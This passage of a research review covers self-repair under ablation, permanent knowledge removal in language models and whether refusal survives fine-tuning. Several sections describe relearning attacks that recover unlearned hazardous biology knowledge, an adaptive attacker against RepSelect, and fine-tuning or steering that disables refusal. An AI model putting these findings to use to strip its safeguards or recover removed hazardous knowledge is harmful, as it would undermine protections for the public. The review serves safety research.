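The best-documented case of replacement is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating all three name movers changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

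To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured the damage from ablating each head, both in the intact model and after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by the increase. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with at most 67% for methods that examine only the intact model. To check that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, they repeated the search after ablating 16 other trios of heads that did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also held the heads their method had picked out at their original outputs while the name movers were missing. The margin dropped sharply, so the repair depended on a change in those heads' outputs.

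Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of the neurons' signal and measured the contribution of other directions downstream. A strength of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. Each contribution followed a straight line,

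$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number describing how the direction responds to the core neurons. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with negative slopes. A counterweight opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens, like the neuron in the worked example. A component that switched on only when the signal failed would show a flat line followed by a rise.

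The two accounts can both be true of the same head. If a head's own contribution is 2 and its slope is −2, it contributes $2 - 2 = 0$ in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone. The head looks dormant in tests of the intact model alone, but it responds to the signal by the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

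Their evidence covers signals within the natural range, beyond which the response levels off. They also chose directions whose output favoured words connected with truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Adjusting one or two neurons also probably changes the size of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output.

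Cancellation can offset only a limited amount of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the retrieved token suppressed it less at each step, and by the tenth removal almost no suppression was left. The net response from backup heads grew over the same steps.

### What a small effect shows

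If ablating a component has little effect, the model can produce the output without it on the inputs tested. The component may still contribute in the intact model, and the model may have more than one way of producing the output. Researchers can test whether components stand in for each other by ablating them together. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ablating one does no damage but ablating both does full damage, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. If the job needs both heads in sequence, ablating either one does full damage, so the separate damages add up to more than the joint damage. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times the sum of the separate damages, as expected if the two groups can stand in for each other.

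*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found signs of both arrangements in induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by attending to what followed it earlier. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repetition. The smallest losses, 4.7% and 3.6%, were in two of the larger GPT-2 models. In the four models where these heads mattered on their own, ablating them and separately ablating the rest of a wider group of connected heads caused losses that added up to well over the loss from ablating the whole group, so the group contained heads that depended on one another.

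Rushing and Nanda remarked anecdotally that induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair. The newer result doesn't quite contradict them. Other heads may already do the same job in the intact model, so losing five heads would change little even if no other component adjusted in response.

Damage from several ablations can also be hard to trace to one component. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) built 54 lesions, most of them sets of several heads, each chosen to produce a particular language impairment. With the lesion in place, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly. Restoring the most useful single head raised the median to 5.5, and restoring all the heads raised it to 8, close to the intact models' 8.5.

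### Ablated states are unlike anything in training

A large effect is also hard to interpret, because ablation can give later layers activations that no text would produce. Those layers never received such activations in training, so the damage may come from this mismatch as well as from the loss of the component's function.

All the usual replacements give later layers unnatural inputs to some degree. Zero ablation does this when a head's output is never close to zero, and it also tends to shrink the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated one Pythia-160M head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, and the final layer norm's divisor got smaller every time. Resample ablation did the same on about 91% of those tokens. A mean can be just as unnatural as zero. If a neuron is at +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, its mean is 0, a value it may never take. Resampling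 uses a value the component really produces, but from a different text than the rest of the activations.

Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how far zero can be from a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The neutral midpoint is $m = 5$ and the difference is $\Delta = 4 - 6 = -2$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives it the strength

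$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

which for $v = 0$ comes to $2 \times 5/(-2) = -5$. The false statement itself would give only −1. Zeroing this neuron doesn't take away its opinion on whether the statement is true. It sends a signal for "false" five times as strong as a real false statement would. Directional ablation has the same weakness, since it sets the activation along a direction to zero whether or not zero is a normal value there.

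Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) take the problem into account when they interpret their results in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component to zero, in five models of about a billion weights each. A second language model checked more than 112,000 replies for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some lesioned models repeated a sentence indefinitely or produced only "the, the, the". Lesions in feed-forward blocks led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic replies than lesions in attention components.

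Because zeroed weights can create states unlike those in training, Roll and colleagues describe the results as a "controlled stress test" of the model and do not claim to have found what each component normally does. When they replaced the weights in one of the models with their average values, they got similar results. In the same model, randomly zeroing the same number of weights did not shorten the replies or narrow their vocabulary as the targeted lesions did. Attention and feed-forward lesions still had different effects when they compared lesions that shifted the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts. These checks make it less likely that the choice to set weights to zero, or the amount of damage, explains the pattern, but the lesioned states may still be unlike those in training.

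The choice of random control also matters. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the wider group for Pythia-2.8B, 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, destroyed 97.1% of the gain from repetition. Ablating an equally large random set of the other heads destroyed 2.9%. A control set matched to the group layer by layer destroyed 90.5%, but it had to reuse 222 of the group's own heads because some layers had too few others. Someone who saw only the layer-matched control might conclude that the group mattered little more than other heads.

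If ablating a component has a large effect with several replacement values, and a much larger effect than comparable random ablations, the output probably depends on that component. This doesn't show that the component stores the ability, because a component that other parts of the model need for all kinds of text would pass the same checks if researchers tested only one ability. They also need to show that other abilities survive the ablation.

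### Pruning and retraining

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens when researchers permanently ablate neurons and then retrain the model. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the models on the original task.

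The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the names that it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
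| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it after two epochs of retraining. Lo and colleagues then looked for the neurons that responded strongly to place names. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of them (22%), and afterwards the fourth layer did (20%). One neuron in the fifth layer had previously responded most to tokens such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Thoroughbred", but after retraining its strongest tokens included "Maltese" and "Damascus". Neurons that came to respond to place names tended to have responded to similar words before, although Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose.

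Part of the shift between layers follows from the method, which ranks neurons against one another. Pruning had removed the highest-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layer, so the top remaining ones were likely to be in other layers even if no neuron had changed. The new responses of individual neurons are better evidence that the concept moved.

The ablation was also much less selective than the term "place-name neurons" suggests. In DistilBERT, the score for place names fell about 95%, from 0.959 to 0.049, while the score for all names fell 96%. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names instead, the overall score fell almost as far, to 0.037. Removing half of a small network destroyed performance on the whole task both times, so these results do not show a dissociation between kinds of names.

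The random baseline, which Lo and colleagues report only for DistilGPT2, raises a further doubt. Pruning random neurons cut the model's score by about half, while pruning the supposedly critical neurons cut it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues say the steeper fall is to be expected because random neurons probably don't represent coherent concepts. But if the task depended on the targeted neurons, pruning them should have lowered the score more. The difference more likely comes from where the pruned neurons were. In DistilGPT2, the last layer held about 26% of the neurons most responsive to place names and the lowest layer only 1%, so random pruning probably damaged the lowest layer far more than targeted pruning did, and damage there affects every layer above it. Roll and colleagues similarly found that lesions in the early layers did the most harm, while lesions in roughly the last 30% of the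 layers had almost no effect.

The recovery is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than its speed suggests. Lo and colleagues retrained the pruned models on the same labelled task, whose labels mark which words are place names. Two epochs on its nearly 15,000 training sentences supply about 30,000 labelled examples, and the original fine-tuning took only three epochs. DistilGPT2 even ended with a higher score than it had before pruning, so the retraining certainly taught it something. Deeb and Roger held some facts back from retraining, but Lo and colleagues did not hold back any names, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the recovery came from surviving knowledge and how much from the labels.

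The experiment shows that half the network can perform the task after brief training. To test whether the remaining neurons still held some of the ability, researchers could compare the pruned model with an oracle model, a DistilBERT that never learned the task but lost the same neurons and received the same two epochs of training.

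## Has any method removed knowledge for good?

The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. But training such a model takes about as much compute as training the original, so researchers have looked for methods that take less. Some direct the knowledge into a part of the network that can then be deleted, some distill an unlearned model into fresh weights, and others edit the finished model more carefully. In general, the more of the model a method rebuilds, the stronger the evidence that the knowledge is gone.

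### Leaving the target out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological weapons. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged every training document that contained two or more of them. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training set's documents. In the last stage of training, the weak version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

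They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method related to RMU that makes the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction.

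O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Łucki and colleagues' RMU model may have learned a shortcut like this from its five examples. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also scored 1,076 questions without showing the models any options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on these.

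The researchers saw no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology, but the models were weak for their size because training stopped once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. When they supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held once an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This is a limit of filtering as a safeguard, not evidence against removal, since the model reads the answer in the prompt rather than recalling it.

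O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering by having another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, then mixing the results into the last stage of training. They hoped wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than missing ones. The attempt failed, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the biology-like text taught them enough to exploit clues in the questions.

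### Confining the target to a part that can be deleted

A filter works only as well as it recognises the target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in O'Brien's project has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous text, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that trains the model on all the text but controls which weights learn from it. The method multiplies the updates by a mask that depends on the example, so that text about the target changes only a chosen region of the network. After training, the developer deletes that region.

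Labelling some of the target text seems to be enough for the chosen region of a network to learn the rest too. In one model, Cloud and colleagues let predictions of the word "California" update only the weights that write to a single position in the activations. After training, that position was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not restricted the updates for those words. They call this absorption. Once the chosen region can predict something about California, it also helps predict related text. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

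Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The target was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing beat filtering, because filtering left the unlabelled stories in the training data. When they labelled all of them, filtering resisted relearning best, and routing was no more robust than RMU once they corrected for the general damage that routing does.

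They also tried a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69 and the loss on general web text by even more, 1.94. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then gave it 20 steps of relearning on two hazardous documents. The loss ended 0.182 above its original value on biology and 0.032 above it on general text, which means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before in biology and 3% less elsewhere. The deletion was selective in the end, but relearning on only two documents is a weak attack. It is also hard to say whether the 17% drop means the model lost most of what it knew about virology, because there was no model that had never read any virology to compare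 it with.

Shilov and colleagues ran a much stronger test on a variant that they call selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small group $\theta_f$, reserved for the target, and the rest, $\theta_r$. For text with the target label, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \;\rightarrow\; \left(\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L},\; 0\right),$$

so only the reserved weights change. For some of the other text they set $\theta_f$ to zero while the model makes its predictions, which teaches the rest of the network to manage without it. The remaining text trains all the weights as usual. At the end they set $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

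Researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They then fine-tuned this model and three others on an equal mixture of biology and other text, until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

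| Model | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. The masked model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn biology, which is close to teaching the subject again, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. The two filtered models also differ slightly, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology. Relearning speed thus depends partly on what a model knows about related subjects.

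Masking made training about 5% to 6% less efficient, and the final model was somewhat worse at general text than the filtered ones. That weakness alone may slow relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were as poor at general text as the masked model. In the later stages of relearning, the masked model matched the early-stopped model trained without only the biology articles. General weakness therefore explains part of the masked model's apparent advantage over that filter, but not its large advantage over RMU.

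Another experiment measured how much of the target knowledge leaks into the rest of the network when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as they would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, or 0.7% as many. Leakage also shrank as they enlarged the model from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but even their largest model was far smaller than the ones people worry about and too small for a meaningful test of hazardous knowledge.

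### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering and masking require a developer to act before or during pretraining, whereas distillation starts from a finished model. Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment had shown that a student with random starting weights does not inherit its teacher's hidden abilities. A developer with a finished model seldom has an oracle to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot inherit knowledge in the teacher's weights that never affects those outputs.

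With all three unlearning methods tested in the small Korean and arithmetic models, the student relearned the target more slowly than the teacher did. In some cases it relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten multiplication and division. Training the model towards equal probabilities for every token left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the retained operations and 1.3% on the forgotten ones, and its student was more robust to relearning.

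Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues reduce this cost with a procedure called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise like that used to initialize a new model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of damage. If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, noise replaces the old weights and the damaged copy starts from scratch. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which Lee and colleagues used in their main comparison, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random draw. They then distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers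 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted abilities, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

They score robustness on a scale that runs from the unlearned model to one trained on filtered data:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten ability after the relearning attack. A score of 0 means that noise and distillation added nothing, and 1 means that the result is as hard to reteach as a model that never had the ability. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 increased both the robustness and the cost. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The attacks lasted up to 500 steps, and under the same attacks two other methods designed to resist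 relearning lost much of their protection.

The noise mattered little in most settings. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding any noise can also work, even though multiplying every weight by 0.4 destroys no information, since dividing by 0.4 restores the original weights. Any loss of information must therefore happen during distillation, as the student rebuilds its abilities and overwrites what was there. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that it overwrites the target knowledge, so the case for removal depends on the relearning curves.

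UNDO's results were less impressive on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights, shrinking the weights by a quarter and adding no noise. They then tried seven kinds of relearning attack on the biology and computer security parts of WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. That is plausible, but testing it would take much more computation.

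### Why ordinary edits come undone

Most unlearning methods only adjust the finished model, and Xiao and colleagues trace their weakness to the directions in which they move the activations. They apply principal component analysis to a model's activations on the forget set and call the few directions with the most variance dominant components. The long tail of other directions are minor components. For each component $v_k$ they measure how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack reverses:

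$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

The activations are $h_o$ in the original model, $h_u$ after unlearning and $h_r$ after relearning. A recovery ratio of 1 means relearning has completely undone the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and their recovery ratios were often above 90%. The minor components recovered less.

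Xiao and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for this ratio after $T$ steps of relearning:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 3% of the change along the minor one. The formula assumes that the changes are small enough to treat as linear and that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text.

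Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it with two base methods, RMU and MLP breaking, which turns the output of the feed-forward blocks away from its original direction. They also combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which strips dominant components from the gradient. These are percentage scores on the computer security questions, before and after Deeb and Roger's retraining test, and on MMLU:

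| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Adding MCU alone to RMU hardly helped, and it lowered general ability further. The gains came from combining MCU with CIR, though CIR alone accounts for much of the improvement over plain RMU, including nearly all of the recovery in MMLU scores. The best combination ends about 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU.

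### Edits that last longer

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reach a similar diagnosis from the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the leading directions for hazardous biology respond to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even to "the" and "in", while the weaker ones respond to specialised phrases such as "plasmid-only reverse genetics". When they simulated an attacker with 50 steps of fine-tuning, 34% of the attacker's change, among the directions they analysed, fell within the top 50. The share was 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods. Editing the leading directions changes what biology text has in common with other text, so it damages general ability and an attacker can easily reverse it.

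RepSelect weakens the leading directions before making the edit. If $v_i$ are the top $k$ directions and $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of each, it replaces an activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i.$$

The weakest of the $k$ directions is left unchanged, and one ten times as strong keeps a tenth of its contribution. The method does the same to the error signals that flow backwards through the network. Only about 6% of RepSelect's own change falls within the top 50 directions.

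Sondej and colleagues tested three models, with between 8 and 15.7 billion weights, on five forget sets, three of knowledge and two of tendencies such as flattery. They stopped every method once it had done the same small amount of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the models for ten passes through related material that the test did not use, and kept the attacker's best result. RepSelect reduced the probability of forgotten answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method. That ratio makes RepSelect look better than it is, because older methods such as NPO and RMU barely forgot anything within so tight a limit on damage. In absolute terms, the probability of the hazardous biology answers in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after the attack, which is about double but still low. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

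They also tested an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and confines all fine-tuning to the weak directions that RepSelect edits. This attack recovered less than plain fine-tuning, 0.023 against 0.033. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, but they tested only one way of using that knowledge, which limited the attacker to the directions in which learning is slowest.

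*Unlearning That Lasts* takes a gentler approach called JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions, and measures the distance to that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its gradient is small when the model is far from the target. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The gradient with respect to the model's logits has an L1 norm of $2(1-q)$ under the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When $q$ is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. JensUn therefore starts with small changes, which a matching loss on the retain set can balance, and training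 can continue for longer without ruining the model.

The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the eruption of Krakatoa. A question counted as forgotten only if the model failed every one of many rewordings. JensUn cut accuracy on this measure from 76% to 0%, while accuracy on related questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0% and MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% of the forgotten answers when unlearning had run for 200 steps, but only 3% when it had run for 400. The strongest attack fine-tuned the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the other three. Accuracy on those three was 5% after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000.

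With 20 questions per topic, 15% is 9 answers out of 60. The answers are names, dates and places, which a model is unlikely to guess. Those nine were therefore probably still in the weights, and the others may have been too. JensUn made the knowledge much harder to reach than older methods did, but did not remove all of it.

Good scores on the usual benchmarks can't replace testing with these attacks. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report the best average results on three benchmark families, using models of 1 to 7 billion weights whose answers contained almost none of the content they were meant to forget. Sondej and colleagues point out that two of the three, TOFU and MUSE, include no relearning attacks. BLADE also changes only its adapters, small sets of added weights that make up about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7-billion-weight model. Switching off the adapters restores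 the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present as a convenience. It also means that the knowledge is only suppressed for anyone who has the adapters as a separate file.

### Does slow relearning mean that the knowledge is gone?

Slow relearning is weak evidence of removal unless it is compared with how long a model that never had the knowledge takes to learn it. In small models, selective gradient masking and UNDO passed this test: the treated models relearned the target about as slowly as models that never had it. Models treated with JensUn and RepSelect relearned much more slowly than models treated with older methods, but those experiments did not include a model that never had the knowledge for comparison.

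Edits in particular call for caution, because under Xiao and colleagues' formula they only delay recovery. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the attacker's gradients along minor components average out, so even unlimited fine-tuning could not reliably reconstruct those components. If so, the knowledge might be safe from fine-tuning but still present, and steering the model's activations, as Xiang and colleagues did, or reading them with a probe could reach it.

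How much this matters depends on the reason for unlearning. If recovering hidden knowledge takes as much work as teaching it, someone who wants to misuse the model gains nothing from it, so equal relearning speed is nearly as good as removal. Equal relearning speed is a weaker assurance for a private address, because a single successful extraction by any route discloses the address.

O'Brien and colleagues have released their 6.9-billion-weight models, both the one trained on everything and those trained without the hazardous biology, so edits can now be tested directly at a more realistic scale. Researchers could apply JensUn or RepSelect to the model trained on everything, then run the same 10,000-step attack on the edited model and the filtered ones. If the edited model relearned the hazardous biology faster, the edit would have left some of that knowledge in place.

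## Do refusal, misaligned behaviour and moral judgement come back too?

Models can lose and regain dispositions as well as facts. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user. Deeb and Roger split facts into independent parts, but investigators can't do this with a disposition, because a model trained to refuse requests about burglary will probably start refusing requests about fraud too, even if it never refused them before. To show that a disposition has come back, an investigator needs either training data with no examples of it or a comparison model that never had it.

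### Refusal and the recognition of harm

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a small intervention can disable this refusal while leaving most other abilities intact. The model may then no longer recognise harm, or it may recognise harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models often still recognise harm.

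They studied three chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) and read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations for requests that the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model had answered mostly lay closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the later position the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused the request.

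Zhao and colleagues score how strongly a model registers a request as harmful by comparing its activations $h_l$ in each layer $l$ with the two averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmless}})\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and a positive score means that the request lies closer to the harmful average.

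They also steered the models with a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and all of them with the refusal direction. To separate the two effects, they followed each harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, by asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved Qwen2 from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

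This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves that judgement unchanged, because "No" is also a word of refusal. If the refusal direction made the model judge a request slightly more harmful but pushed it harder towards words of refusal, the answer would still be "No".

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply with harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed, so the models still seemed to recognise them as harmful. They report that the internal representation of refusal also changed little, although the models had stopped refusing. The fine-tuning seems to have left both signals in place and changed their effect on the reply, which would make the loss of refusal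 a case of suppression.

Unmodified models also recognised harm inconsistently. Among harmful requests that the models answered anyway, the score classified 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. When the two newer models failed to refuse, they therefore often failed to recognise the harm too, at least by this score. The score's cut-off of zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best value may be different.

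Even where recognition of harmful prompts survives, it may owe little to safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a benign one. The rate was 0.946 to 0.976 for safety-trained models and 0.907 to 0.944 for their base models, which had no safety training. A classifier that only counted the words in each prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846. Models apparently learn most of this distinction in pretraining, so a surviving harmfulness signal doesn't show that any safety training has survived.

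### Restoring refusal without retraining

Refusal can also weaken by accident. When developers fine-tune a chat model on medical, legal or financial text, it often refuses fewer harmful requests, even if the text itself is harmless. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair some of this damage by editing the weights directly. They take a direction $r$ associated with refusal in the original model, and change a layer of the fine-tuned model so that its output $h$ becomes

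$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r\cdot\Pi h)\,r.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts.

The edit amplifies any component along $r$ that the fine-tuned model still produces. If fine-tuning had removed that component, $r\cdot\Pi h$ would be zero and the edit would do nothing. A successful repair therefore suggests that some of the refusal signal remained and that later layers still responded to it. But the direction comes from the original model, so the repair doesn't show that the fine-tuned model could have recovered refusal by itself.

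Chhabra and colleagues tried a simpler version, without $\Pi$, on Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on medical text. An automated attack on the model's refusals succeeded 31% of the time before the edit and 4% afterwards. When they used a direction taken from the fine-tuned model instead, the rate fell only to 25%. The damage in this model was limited, since it still refused all the harmful requests when they were asked plainly. The edit raised the success rate of another attack from 1.4% to 2.8%.

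Making a model refuse is easy, as Zhao and colleagues showed by steering Llama 3, but making it refuse only harmful requests is harder. Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in refusals of harmless requests, so the edited models still distinguished them from harmful ones. Base models do this almost as well, however, so the ability need not come from safety training. Applying the same edit to a model that was never trained to refuse would show how much of the restored refusal depends on the earlier training.

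### Misaligned behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

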